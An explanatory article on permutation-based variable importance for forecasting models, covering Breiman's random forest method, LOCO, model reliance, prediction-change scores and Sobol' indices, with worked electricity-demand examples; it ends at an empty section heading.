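# Model-agnostic variable importance computed from a forecaster's prediction function

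## What does it mean for a forecaster to rely on an input?

Permutation importance measures how much a fitted forecasting model uses each of its input variables. The analyst shuffles one variable's values among the rows of a dataset, so that they no longer match the rest of each row, and records how much the model's predictions change or how much worse they get. Leo Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001) for a single family of models. It is now used with models of every kind, including ones whose workings the analyst cannot see. Several other measures are also called "variable importance", and some of them measure quite different things.

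### A small forecaster

A utility wants to forecast electricity demand on summer afternoons. It has a table with one row per day. Each row holds three inputs (also called features, covariates or predictors): the temperature at the airport, the temperature at a weather station downtown, and whether the day falls on a weekend. The row also holds the outcome, the demand in megawatts that the utility metered that afternoon.

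A training procedure, say linear regression, takes this table and returns a fitted model. For present purposes a fitted model is its prediction function, the rule that takes a row of inputs and returns a forecast. Suppose it came out as

forecast = 400 + 20 × airport temperature − 80 × weekend

with "weekend" equal to 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 otherwise. On a Tuesday at 30 degrees the forecast is 1,000 megawatts. The downtown reading does not appear, so this function ignores it. A neural network has a prediction function too, only one that nobody could take in by reading it. A model like that, or one whose owner keeps the internals secret, is a black-box forecaster.

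A loss turns the error of a forecast into a number. With squared error, the usual choice for quantities, a forecast of 1,000 against a metered demand of 1,030 has a loss of 30² = 900. Averaging this loss over rows gives the mean squared error. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, the rows used to fit it, so a low error on those rows is weak evidence that it will forecast new rows well. Analysts therefore keep some rows out of training as test data and measure the loss on those.

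### Three questions under one name

Someone at the utility now asks how important the airport temperature is. Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, points out that this question could mean at least three things. It could be about the population, meaning weather and demand in the world, and would then have an answer even if nobody had ever fitted a model. It could be about a class of models, meaning how much worse the forecasts would be if the utility had to train the same sort of model without that column. Or it could be about one fitted model, whose prediction function is already fixed, including its mistakes. Permutation importance is about the fitted model, as is everything that follows unless otherwise stated.

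A forecaster may rely on an input that has no predictive value in the world, or make little use of one that does. If poor training data led it to rely heavily on a useless input, a score that reports this heavy reliance is correct. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) also point out in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* that a faithful description of what a model relies on need not reflect the variable's predictive value in the population.

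The split is clearest when two inputs are near-duplicates. Suppose the airport and downtown stations are so close that their readings are nearly identical. Temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, demand rises by 20 megawatts per degree, and an unpredictable remainder has a standard deviation of 30 megawatts. Forecaster A puts a coefficient of 20 on the airport reading and nothing on the downtown one, Forecaster B puts 10 on each, and Forecaster C puts all 20 on downtown. On any real day the three give the same forecast, and each has a mean squared error of 900, but their errors differ when one column is shuffled at a time.

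| Forecaster | Error, nothing shuffled | Error, airport shuffled | Error, downtown shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20 and 0) | 900 | 20,900 | 900 |
| B (10 and 10) | 900 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| C (0 and 20) | 900 | 900 | 20,900 |

The mean squared difference between a day's own temperature and one drawn at random from the other days is twice the variance, or 2 × 25 = 50. Forecaster A multiplies the temperature difference by 20, which adds 20² × 50 = 20,000 to the squared error. Forecaster B multiplies it by 10, which adds 5,000. These increases are loss-increase scores, the form of permutation importance that requires the true outcomes. The scores differ between forecasters that no accuracy test could tell apart, and they should, because the forecasters use the airport reading differently. If the airport thermometer failed, forecaster A's predictions could become much worse, while forecaster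 C's would not change.

Nothing about the world changed between the rows of that table. Yet the question about the world turns out to need sharpening as well. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define several population measures, three of which give a size:

- Marginal importance compares the best possible forecast from one input alone with the best constant forecast. Each thermometer scores 20² × 25 = 10,000.
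- Conditional importance is what an input adds once all the others are known. Each thermometer scores zero.
- Shapley importance averages the added value over every order in which the inputs could arrive. The two thermometers share the credit, 5,000 each.

An input's marginal importance can be smaller than its conditional importance, as an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen shows. Let the outcome be the product of two independent standard normal variables, Z and W, plus noise, and let Q be an imperfect proxy for Z whose correlation with Z is ρ. None of the three helps predict the outcome by itself, so every marginal importance is zero, but the conditional importances are 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q.

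Near-duplicates turn up in real data too. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) reanalyzed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 inputs and survival or death as the outcome. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had earlier resampled the dataset 500 times and reselected the important variables each time. None of the four variables picked by an original analysis was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and Diaconis and Efron warned against taking those four too seriously. Breiman fitted a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and its importance scores were highest for variables 12 and 17. A forest that used only variable 12 misclassified 14.3% of test patients, as did one that used only variable 17, and using both was no better, so either variable could replace the other. When one was selected, the other tended not to be, which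 kept the count for each low, although at least one of them appeared in seven of the ten selections that Diaconis and Efron had printed.

### Training again without the input

To find out how much a class of models needs an input, the standard method is to take the input away and train again. Lei and colleagues proposed it under the name leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). First fit a model f on the training rows with every input present. Then delete input j from those same rows and run the same training procedure again, which gives a second model, f₋ⱼ. For a new row with inputs x and outcome y, the quantity

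Δⱼ = |y − f₋ⱼ(x)| − |y − f(x)|

is the extra error that comes from not having input j. Lei and colleagues used absolute error. The definition in *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), a paper on tests of variable importance, allows any loss L and averages over the test rows:

LOCO(j) = average of [ L(f₋ⱼ(x), y) − L(f(x), y) ]

When the utility deletes the airport column, the regression moves the whole coefficient of 20 to the downtown reading, the error stays at 900, and LOCO is zero. LOCO is also zero for the downtown column, but deleting both columns raises the error from 900 to 10,900. In his reply to commentators on *The Two Cultures*, Breiman wrote that the meaning of "important" had puzzled him "on and off for quite a while", and he noted that deleting one of two highly correlated variables leaves accuracy unchanged while deleting both may reduce it greatly. One remedy is to delete whole groups of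 inputs together, which *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for importance measures, lists as leave-one-group-out.

Researchers classify LOCO differently. Dorador treats it as the typical measure for a model class. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call what it measures "algorithm reliance", because the training algorithm is all the two fitted models share. They object that comparing two models cannot show how much either one relies on the input. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen instead pair LOCO with a population target, conditional importance. They show that under squared error, LOCO converges to that target if both fitted models converge to the best possible prediction functions.

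These positions are compatible, but the "if" matters a great deal. A linear regression fitted to the product example above will find no slope on Z or on W, however many rows it gets. Dropping W then doesn't increase the regression's error, so LOCO for W goes to zero even though W's conditional importance is 1. LOCO comes close to measuring a fact about the world only when the class of models is rich enough and the data plentiful; otherwise it measures a fact about the class.

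LOCO also takes more computation than permutation importance. With p inputs, it requires p + 1 rounds of training instead of one, and Dorador notes that this can make it infeasible for some model classes and for data with many inputs. A person who can query a forecaster but has neither its training data nor its training procedure cannot compute LOCO for it.

### Breiman's procedure for random forests

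Breiman wanted importance scores from a single run of training. A decision tree is a sequence of questions about the inputs ("is the airport above 28 degrees?") that ends in a prediction, and a random forest is a large collection of such trees that vote on the prediction. His account deals with classification, so the outcome in the utility example is now whether demand passed the level at which the reserve plant has to start.

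1. Draw a new training set from the original one by picking rows at random with replacement, until it has as many rows as the original. Some rows come up twice or more, and about a third never come up. Those are the "out-of-bag" rows for this draw.
2. Grow a tree on the drawn rows. At each branching point, pick a small group of inputs at random and split on the best of them. Do not prune the tree afterwards.
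3. Take the tree's out-of-bag rows, which it has never seen, and shuffle the values of one input among them. Run the altered rows down the tree and save the class it assigns to each. Do this for every input in turn.
4. Repeat for all the trees. Breiman used 1,000.
5. For each row, and for each shuffled input, count the votes of those trees for which the row was out of bag. Compare the winning class with the true one. Over all rows this gives a misclassification rate with that input "noised up".
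6. Report the percentage increase of that rate over the ordinary out-of-bag rate, in which nothing was shuffled.

Each tree shuffles an input only once, but with 1,000 trees a given row receives votes from well over 300 of them, each under a different shuffle, so the random effect of any single shuffle mostly averages out.

Later accounts usually give a slightly different recipe. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in their textbook chapter *Random Forests*, compute the drop in accuracy for each tree and then average over the trees. Föge, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure*, define the regression version in the same way, as the rise in squared error on a tree's out-of-bag rows, averaged over rows and then over trees. The software moved toward this recipe early. Liaw and Wiener (2002), whose R package wraps programs by Breiman and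 his collaborator Adele Cutler, describe calculations that go "tree by tree" in *Classification and Regression by randomForest*.

The two recipes can give different results. Suppose 60 percent of the relevant trees classify a row correctly before shuffling and 55 percent do so afterwards. The majority is still right, so the row adds nothing to the score in Breiman's original version, but the later recipe, which averages over trees, records a loss of five percentage points. The original measures how much the forest as a whole relies on the input, while the later recipe measures how much a typical tree does.

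Breiman tried the procedure on a forest that predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest trained on that vote alone did about as well as one trained on all sixteen. In a diabetes dataset with eight inputs, input 2 had by far the highest score, followed by input 8. A forest with input 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for a forest with all eight. Adding input 8 to input 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, whereas adding the lower-ranked input 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that input 8 carries some of the same information as input 2. Input 8's score correctly reflected the full forest's use of it, but a forest that already had input 2 gained little from adding it. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman add that the score does not measure what would happen if a variable were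 unavailable, because a refitted model could use other variables in its place.

Some of this depends on the forest. Out-of-bag rows exist only because each tree trains on its own resample, and votes can be counted only because each tree casts one. The treatment of duplicates also depends partly on the forest. Each branching point considers a random handful of inputs, so two identical inputs get picked about equally often and receive similar scores, as in forecaster B. A training procedure that uses only one of the pair produces forecaster A or C.

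The central step, which is to shuffle a column, collect the predictions and compare the losses, doesn't require trees. An ordinary test set can replace the out-of-bag rows, and Fisher and colleagues shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead of to each tree, so the measure no longer depends on having a forest. Breiman had already done something similar "out of curiosity" with the hepatitis data, when he shuffled the inputs of a logistic regression on held-out patients. Variables 12 and 17, which ranked highest in the forest, were not among the regression's top three. The regression was a weak model, with an error of 17.4%, compared with 12.3% for the forest and 20.6% for predicting that every patient survives. Breiman thought it had probably missed the important variables because of its poor accuracy. But its ranking could still have correctly described what that particular regression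 relied on.

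## How is importance computed from predictions alone?

Permutation importance requires only two sets of predictions from the model, one made before a variable's values are shuffled and one made after. The loss-increase score measures how much the loss, computed against the true outcomes, rises after the shuffle. The prediction-change score measures how much the predictions themselves change, so it doesn't require outcomes. The two scores tend to agree for a good model, but for a bad one the loss-increase score can be negative while the prediction-change score is large.

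### The rise in error

To compute loss-increase scores, the analyst needs the fitted model f, a loss, and n rows with their outcomes.

1. Run every row through f, compute the loss of each prediction, and average the losses. This is the original error.
2. Shuffle the column of one input, j, and leave the other columns and the outcomes where they are.
3. Run the altered rows through the same f, without refitting it, and average the losses again.
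4. Subtract the original error from the new one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles, B times in all, and average the B differences, so that the score depends less on the luck of one shuffle.
6. Put the column back in order and move on to the next input.

Merrick, in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, gives a compact statement of what this procedure estimates. Let X stand for the inputs of a random row and Y for its outcome. Let Z be a value from the distribution of input j, drawn independently of the row. The importance of input j is then

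E[ L(f(X with Z in place of Xⱼ), Y) ] − E[ L(f(X), Y) ]

where L is the loss and E is the average over the population. Z is as likely as Xⱼ to take any given value, but it carries no information about Y. An older measure for neural networks, which Fisher and colleagues mention as a relative of this one, adds random noise to the input instead. That changes the distribution of the column, and unless the noise is very large it leaves some of the information in place.

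Fisher and colleagues describe the same operation with pairs of rows. Take two rows at random and give one of them the other's value of input j. The expected loss of f on the altered row is e_switch(f), and its expected loss on an untouched row is e_orig(f). They define model reliance as the ratio

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

When model reliance is the ratio e_switch(f) / e_orig(f), a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that scrambling leaves it unchanged. Model reliance can also be defined as the difference e_switch(f) − e_orig(f), which is the loss-increase score. Breiman's percentage increase is the ratio minus one, times 100.

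The ratio and the difference always rank one model's inputs in the same order, because e_orig is the same for every input, but they can behave differently when the data change. Shuffling the airport column raised forecaster A's error from 900 to 20,900, a ratio of about 23. If the unpredictable part of demand had a standard deviation of 60 megawatts instead of 30, the errors would be 3,600 and 23,600. The difference would still be 20,000, but the ratio would fall to 6.6, even though the prediction function is the same. The ratio has the advantage of having no units, but it mixes the model's use of an input with the noisiness of the outcome, and it is undefined for a model that makes no errors.

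For a table of n rows, Fisher and colleagues combine each row with every other row's value of input j, which makes n(n − 1) altered rows. They don't pair a row with its own value, because that would bias the estimate of e_switch. An ordinary random shuffle gives one row its own value back on average. This multiplies the expected score by (n − 1)/n, making it 25% too small with four rows and 0.1% too small with a thousand.

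### The change in predictions

Measuring the change in outputs, regardless of the error, predates Dorador's proposal. In 2016, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, introduced a family of measures of how much inputs influence the outputs of opaque decision systems. Fisher and colleagues summarize the approach as the expected change in a model's predictions when an analyst permutes a subset of the variables, whether or not the loss changes.

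Dorador calls the newer version Direct Variable Importance. The procedure has fewer requirements, since the column of outcomes has disappeared:

1. Run every row through f and keep the predictions.
2. Permute the column of one input, k, and leave the other columns alone. Dorador uses one fixed permutation here, but the definition works with any.
3. Run the altered rows through f and subtract the new prediction from the old one in each row.
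4. Take the absolute value or the square of each difference, and average over the rows.
5. Do this for every input, then divide each average by their sum, so that the final scores add up to one.

Before step 5, the score for input k is

dₖ = average of d( f(x) − f(x′) )

where x is a row, x′ is the same row with input k permuted, and d(u) is |u| or u². The absolute form is Dorador's default. There is also a root form, which takes the square root of the averaged squares. For a classifier, f returns one probability per class and the average runs over all of them. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the probability of the winning class therefore counts toward the score, while a score based on accuracy would miss it because the predicted class is the same.

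A model with two inputs and four rows is enough to see the arithmetic. Let f = 3a + b.

| Row | a | b | Forecast | a permuted | New forecast | b permuted | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 14 |

Permuting a moves every forecast by 6, and permuting b moves every forecast by 1. The squared changes average 36 and 1, so after normalization a gets 97% of the importance and b gets 3%. The absolute changes average 6 and 1, which gives 86% and 14%. Input a ranks first either way, but b's share is about five times as large with absolute changes as with squared changes.

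The root form agrees with the absolute form here only because every forecast moves by the same amount. All three forms differ in the utility's regression, which adds 20 megawatts per degree of airport temperature and subtracts 80 megawatts on weekends. The figures below assume that temperatures are normally distributed, weekends are two days in seven, and the two inputs are independent.

| Form | Temperature | Weekend | Shares |
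|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 20,000 | 2,612 | 88% and 12% |
| Absolute | 113 | 33 | 78% and 22% |
| Root | 141 | 51 | 73% and 27% |

A statement like "temperature accounts for 88% of the model's reliance" means little unless it specifies the form of the score, such as whether it averages squared or absolute changes in the forecast. The form can even change how inputs rank. An input that moves one forecast in a hundred by 100 megawatts has an average squared change of 100 and an average absolute change of 1. For an input that moves every forecast by 5 megawatts, the averages are 25 and 5. The first input therefore ranks higher under the squared score but lower under the absolute score. Which input matters more depends on how serious large deviations are for the person using the forecasts.

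Normalization also removes the overall size of the effects. The shares sum to 100% even if the forecaster barely responds to any input, and they are undefined if it always returns the same number, because the sum in the denominator is zero. The raw averages, in megawatts or squared megawatts, are therefore worth keeping alongside the shares.

### How the two scores are related

Under squared error, a short piece of algebra connects the loss-increase score to the prediction-change score. For one row, let r = y − f(x) be the residual, the error of the original forecast with its sign. Let d = f(x) − f(x′) be the change in the forecast. The error after permuting is

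y − f(x′) = r + d

and its square is r² + 2rd + d². The original squared error was r². Subtracting it and averaging over the rows gives

loss increase = average of d² + 2 × average of (r × d)

The average of d² is the squared prediction-change score before normalization. Only the last term depends on the outcomes, so any disagreement between the two scores comes from that term.

In the four-row model, the last term can be zero, positive or negative, depending on the outcomes. The model's mean squared error is 1 for every set of outcomes in the table below. The squared prediction changes are always 36 for a and 1 for b, because they do not depend on the outcomes.

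| Outcomes in rows 1 to 4 | Loss increase for a | Loss increase for b |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 10, 14 | 36 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 12, 12 | 36 | 3 |
| 4, 8, 10, 14 | 36 | −1 |

With the outcomes 6, 6, 10, 14, the residuals have no relation to either input, and the scores are equal. The outcomes 6, 6, 12, 12 follow the rule 3a + 3b − 3, so the model gives b a third of its correct weight. Permuting b then increases the error by more than the change in the forecasts alone would suggest, because the errors it adds have the same sign as the existing ones. The outcomes 4, 8, 10, 14 follow the rule 3a − b + 3, so the model has the wrong sign on b, and this permutation happens to make every forecast correct.

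The last term has an expected value of zero when f is the true conditional mean, meaning that f(x) equals the average outcome among all cases with inputs x. The residual r then averages zero at every x. The replacement value comes from an independent row, so r still averages zero when both x and the replacement value are fixed. Fixing both also makes d constant, so the product of r and d averages zero. This holds for every combination of x and replacement value, so it holds overall, and the two scores have the same expected value.

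For a linear regression fitted by least squares, the product of the residual r and the change in prediction d averages to zero over all shuffles of the training rows, even if the true relationship is curved. This is because least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every input in the model, and d for input j is the coefficient times the difference between the input's old and new values.

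Overfitting widens the gap between prediction-change scores and loss-based scores. Suppose the outcomes are pure noise, the inputs are independent, and a flexible model has memorized chance patterns in its training data. Its forecasts for new rows are unrelated to the outcomes. Shuffling an input leaves them unrelated and just as spread out, so the expected loss increase on new rows is zero for every input. The prediction-change scores are positive because shuffling still changes individual forecasts. Both results are correct, since the model uses its inputs but doesn't predict new outcomes any better by doing so.

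For absolute error, there is only an upper bound instead of such an equation. Moving a forecast by 6 can change its distance from the outcome by at most 6, so the average rise in absolute error cannot exceed the average absolute prediction change. The rise can be much smaller. With the outcomes 6, 6, 10 and 14, permuting b moves every forecast by 1, but two errors grow by 1 and two shrink by 1, so the loss increase is zero.

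### Negative scores

A model that has a relationship backwards can get a negative score. Suppose the outcome is y = x, where x has mean zero and variance one, and the model is f = −x. Its error on each row is 2x, so its mean squared error is 4. Shuffling changes the forecast to −x′, where x′ comes from an unrelated row. The error becomes x + x′, and the mean squared error falls to 2. The loss-increase score is therefore −2, and model reliance as a ratio is 0.5. The average squared change in the forecast is 2. This differs from the loss increase because the loss increase also includes the average of 2rd, where r is the original error and d is the original forecast minus the shuffled one. Since rd averages −2, the loss increase is 2 + 2 × (−2) = −2.

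The model f uses only x, so the −2 does not mean that it ignores x. The prediction-change score tests whether a forecaster uses an input, which is what an auditor may need to know. For a user who wants to know whether the input improves the forecasts, the loss-increase score is the right measure, and the −2 is a useful warning. Fisher and colleagues point out that models with a reliance below 1 are typically suboptimal, because there is often another model that does not rely on the input and has an error at least as low. Here a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, compared with 4 for f.

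Good models can also produce negative scores by chance. This happens mainly with weak inputs, because when an input's coefficient shrinks by half, the average of d² in the identity falls to a quarter, but the random fluctuations in the average of r × d only fall by half. Suppose the utility correctly adds humidity to its regression, with an effect of 4 megawatts per standard deviation, and tests the model on 100 days. The expected score is 2 × 4² = 32. With residuals of 30 megawatts, the term 2 × average of (r × d) has a standard deviation of about 34, so the loss-increase score for humidity will be negative about one time in six. The squared prediction-change score has the same expected value but a standard deviation of only about 6, because it doesn't involve the residuals.

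Dorador prefers prediction changes partly because negative values are hard to interpret and get in the way of normalizing to one. To compare the two kinds of score, Dorador set all negative loss-increase scores to zero before normalizing, and described this step as favorable to Breiman's method. Setting the score to zero seems reasonable for the humidity reading, since the negative value is noise around a small positive number. For f = −x, it would erase the most important fact about the model. Before setting negative scores to zero, an analyst should check whether they are small enough to be noise.

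### Linear and additive models

For a linear model, the calculation that gave 20,000 for forecaster A works in general. With βⱼ as the coefficient of input j, the expected squared prediction change is

2 × βⱼ² × Var(Xⱼ)

This is true of any linear model, however poorly it fits. For the loss-increase score, Fisher and colleagues derive an expression that involves the outcome Y as well. Written as a difference, it is

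2βⱼ × [ Cov(Y, Xⱼ) − Σ βₖ Cov(Xₖ, Xⱼ) ]

with the sum running over the other inputs. If the model is correct, the covariance of Y with Xⱼ consists of βⱼ Var(Xⱼ) plus exactly the sum that the formula subtracts, and what remains is again 2βⱼ² Var(Xⱼ). The correlations between inputs cancel out. If the model is wrong and the inputs are uncorrelated, the score is 2βⱼβⱼ* Var(Xⱼ), where βⱼ* is the slope in the true relationship. In other words, the loss-increase score multiplies the model's coefficient by the true one, while the prediction-change score multiplies the model's coefficient by itself. A wrong sign makes only the loss-increase score negative.

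Under this formula, the weekend, with a coefficient of 80, scores lower than temperature, with a coefficient of 20, because the weekend variable runs only from 0 to 1 and has a variance of about 0.2, while temperature has a variance of 25. The choice of units doesn't affect the score, since recording temperature in Fahrenheit would shrink the coefficient by a factor of 1.8 and stretch the standard deviation by the same factor. One can read the ranking straight off the coefficients only when all inputs share a scale, as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) does to establish the correct ranking in a simulated regression with ten inputs. That paper credits the formal connection to Gregorutti and colleagues (2015).

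In the four-row example, a has a sample variance of 5/3, so the formula gives 2 × 9 × 5/3 = 30, which is also the average over all pairs of different rows. The permutation in the table gave a higher value, 36, because it moved every value of a by exactly two, which is slightly more than the difference between a typical pair of rows.

Fisher and colleagues note that the results carry over to additive models, which pass each input through its own curve and add up the results. Shuffling an input is the same as shuffling its transformed values, so the variance of the transformed values replaces βⱼ² Var(Xⱼ). Dorador's simulations use a standard test function that includes the terms 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅, with each input uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A model that had learned this function would have expected squared prediction changes of 4.4 for x₃, 16.7 for x₄ and 4.2 for x₅. The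 curve for x₃ falls and then rises again, so x₃ has no linear correlation with its own contribution, but it still scores slightly higher than x₅.

### The total Sobol' index

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how uncertainty in the inputs of a mathematical model affects its output, reached much the same quantity by another route. Their models are often computer simulations of physical systems. Suppose that all inputs but one are known. How much would the output still vary? The variance depends on the values of the known inputs, so one averages over them:

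Tⱼ = E[ Var( f(X) given all inputs except j ) ]

Huang and Joseph (2024) call this the total Sobol' effect in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*. Dividing it by the variance of f(X) gives the total Sobol' index.

When the inputs are independent, the expected squared change in the prediction after shuffling input j is exactly 2Tⱼ. If every other input is held fixed, the forecast varies only with input j, and the original and shuffled forecasts are two independent draws from the same distribution. Their mean squared difference is therefore twice the variance of that distribution, and averaging this variance over the other inputs gives Tⱼ. The argument requires independence because shuffling draws input j from its overall distribution, which must match its distribution given the other inputs. The two distributions differ when, for example, the airport and downtown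 temperatures are nearly identical.

The usual way of estimating Tⱼ, which goes back to Jansen, makes the resemblance plain. As Vannucci, Siciliano and Saltelli (2024), in *Enhancing Variable Importance in Random Forests*, present it, the analyst draws two random tables of inputs, A and B, with N rows each, and makes a third table by replacing column j of A with column j of B. The estimate is

Tⱼ ≈ (1/2N) × sum over rows of [ f(row of A) − f(same row with column j from B) ]²

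Permutation importance shuffles a column of A to get the replacement column and leaves out the factor of one-half. Vannucci and colleagues credit Antoniadis, Lambert-Lacroix and Poggi (2021) with showing the exact relation between the total index and permutation importance.

"Total" means that the index includes interactions, the effects an input has only in combination with others. Take a model that has learned the earlier product example, f = Z × W, in which neither input is any help alone. If W is known, the forecast still varies with variance W², which averages 1, so T is 1 for Z, and by symmetry it is 1 for W. Shuffling either column gives an average squared change of 2. A result of Fisher and colleagues on binary inputs has the same consequence for medical treatments. If chance decides who gets a treatment and the model is the true conditional mean, the loss-increase score for the treatment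 is

2 × Var(treatment) × [ (average effect)² + variance of the effect between kinds of patient ]

A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero but still gets a positive importance score.

The Sobol' and Dorador normalizations also give different results when inputs interact. The Sobol' total index divides Tⱼ by the variance of the forecasts, while Dorador's normalization divides by the sum of all the scores. In an additive model with independent inputs, the two give the same result. Temperature's 88% share in the squared form is then also its share of the variance in the utility's forecasts. In the product model, all the variance involves both Z and W, so both total indices equal 1, but Dorador's normalization assigns each input 50%.

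Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied Jansen's estimator to neural networks that classify images, using only the networks' outputs. They dimmed or blurred regions of a picture at random and computed a total index for each. In one picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered to the network only when an eye was visible. Independence was easy to ensure because the researchers chose the random masks and could draw each region's value separately.

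Tⱼ describes the prediction function f, whether or not f is accurate. If f is the true conditional mean, Tⱼ also describes how the outcome depends on the inputs. Huang and Joseph show that the total index then equals the drop in R², the share of variance explained, when input j is withheld from the best possible predictor. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, give several equivalent expressions for the same quantity under squared error. One is the increase in error when the best predictor without input j replaces the best predictor with it, which LOCO estimates. Another is half the increase in error when the model stays the same but input j is replaced with a value drawn from its distribution given the other inputs. If the inputs are independent, shuffling input j produces such values.

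Shuffling the only temperature reading that forecaster A uses raised the error twice as much as deleting both temperature columns and retraining. A model trained without an input in effect fills in an average for it, while a model given a shuffled column uses a wrong value as if it were right. Half of the increase from shuffling therefore came from losing the true temperature, and the other half from using a false one in its place.

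## Why does it work for any class of model, and what does it still need?

Permutation importance works for any class of model because it uses the prediction function only to turn rows into predictions. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, notes that such measures require only a mapping from inputs to outputs, with no gradients or other knowledge of the model. Linear regressions, random forests, neural networks and a vendor's scoring service all provide this mapping. The analyst still needs suitable rows and a sensible way to compare predictions, and the forecaster has to accept altered rows.

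### Same predictions, same scores

Two models that return the same predictions for the same rows get the same permutation scores, however they work internally. Measures based on a model's internals lack this property. For example, a reserve plant might start only on days that are both hot and humid, where half of all days are hot, half are humid, and the two are independent. One decision tree splits on heat first and then, on hot days, on humidity. Another splits in the opposite order and makes identical predictions. Split-based importance credits an input with the reduction in error at each split that uses it. In the first tree, the split on heat lowers the mean squared error by 0.0625 and the split on humidity lowers it by 0.125, so humidity looks twice as important. In the second tree, the values are swapped and heat looks twice as important. Shuffling either input changes the prediction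 on a quarter of the days in both trees, so the two inputs get equal permutation scores.

Internal measures also use different units for different models, so their scores can't be compared directly. In *Variable Importance Plots*, Greenwell and Boehmke fitted several models to 500 simulated rows from the test function that Dorador also used. The top input, x₄, scored 4,234 in a single tree, 0.403 in a boosted ensemble of trees and 14.2 in a linear regression, where the score was a t-statistic (the size of a coefficient relative to its uncertainty). The regression included products of inputs and scored each term instead of each input.

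Permutation scores share the units of the loss. A textbook chapter, *Variable's Importance*, compares three models of apartment prices, including a support vector machine (another flexible type of model), and its figures are root mean squared errors.

| Model | Nothing shuffled | Construction year shuffled | Surface shuffled | District shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 282 | 282 | 614 | 1,019 |
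| Random forest | 803 | 852 | 881 | 853 |
| Support vector machine | 985 | 1,042 | 1,097 | 950 |

The regression makes almost no use of the construction year, while the other two models do use it. The support vector machine's error falls when the district is shuffled, so either the model has learned the district's effect badly or the error fell by chance. The sizes of the differences are harder to interpret. The district's score is 15 times as large for the regression as for the forest when measured by the root of the squared error, but only 12 times as large when measured by the squared error itself, because the same increase in squared error raises a large root less than a small one. *Do not explain without context* (2021) adds that a model that generalizes poorly starts with worse performance, which makes its inputs look less important.

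### What each method needs

Gradient methods measure how steeply the forecast changes when an input changes slightly. They suit neural networks but not trees, whose forecasts are step functions with zero gradient almost everywhere. Shapley-value methods divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Some, such as Kernel SHAP, only query the model, filling in the inputs they treat as unknown with values from a set of "background" rows.

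| Method | Needs from the model | Also needs | True outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-based importance | The trees and the gain at each split | Nothing | In training only |
| Gradient methods | The weights, or another source of derivatives | Input rows | No |
| LOCO | The training procedure | Training data and test rows | Yes |
| Conditional permutation | Predictions | Input rows and a model of each input given the others | For loss-increase scores only |
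| Shapley values from queries | Predictions | Rows to explain and background rows | No |
| Permutation importance | Predictions | Input rows | For loss-increase scores only |

Researchers sometimes overlook how little access to a model permutation requires. *LLM4CKD* (2026), a study of language models that screen patients for chronic kidney disease, notes that these models provide no explicit attributions for structured inputs, so it computed Shapley values on a conventional model trained on the same dataset. Those scores describe the conventional model, and two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, as forecasters A and C did. Shuffling columns in the rows sent to the language model would have measured how much the language model itself relied on each input.

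*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) measured variable importance this way for models predicting people's income. It scored each variable by the drop in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The Llama 3 models relied considerably more on occupation than XGBoost, a boosted tree model, which relied more on age and weekly working hours. The language models are now old, so the comparison is of historical interest. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so this score misses changes in the probabilities that preserve that order.

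### Finding rows that the model will accept

A score describes a model on a particular set of rows. Over a whole summer, the utility's regression had squared prediction-change scores of 20,000 for temperature and 2,612 for the weekend. During a spell of steady heat, the standard deviation of temperature might be 1 degree instead of 5. Temperature's score would then fall to 800 and the weekend would rank first, even though the prediction function had not changed. The rows should therefore resemble the cases in which people will use the forecasts. For a prediction-change score, the rows can include days that have not happened yet.

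Some decision-makers cannot respond to altered rows of data. A judge, for example, cannot repeat a hearing with one fact changed. Vebman, who studied how often US Supreme Court Justices interrupt advocates, instead estimated a model of each Justice's behavior and measured the model's reliance on the variables. The quality of the result depends on how closely the model matches the Justice's behavior.

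Forecasting software will usually return a prediction for any row, but a service that checks its inputs might reject a row that marks a Tuesday as a weekend. If the analyst drops the rejected rows, the score covers only the swaps that produced consistent rows.

A forecaster may also use inputs that the analyst did not supply. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes systems in which a language model retrieves evidence, calls tools and revises its forecast. If such a system looks up the weather, shuffling the temperature in the supplied row may barely change the forecast, even though the forecast depends heavily on temperature. To measure that dependence, the analyst also has to switch off retrieval or alter the retrieved material.

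### The prediction function in software

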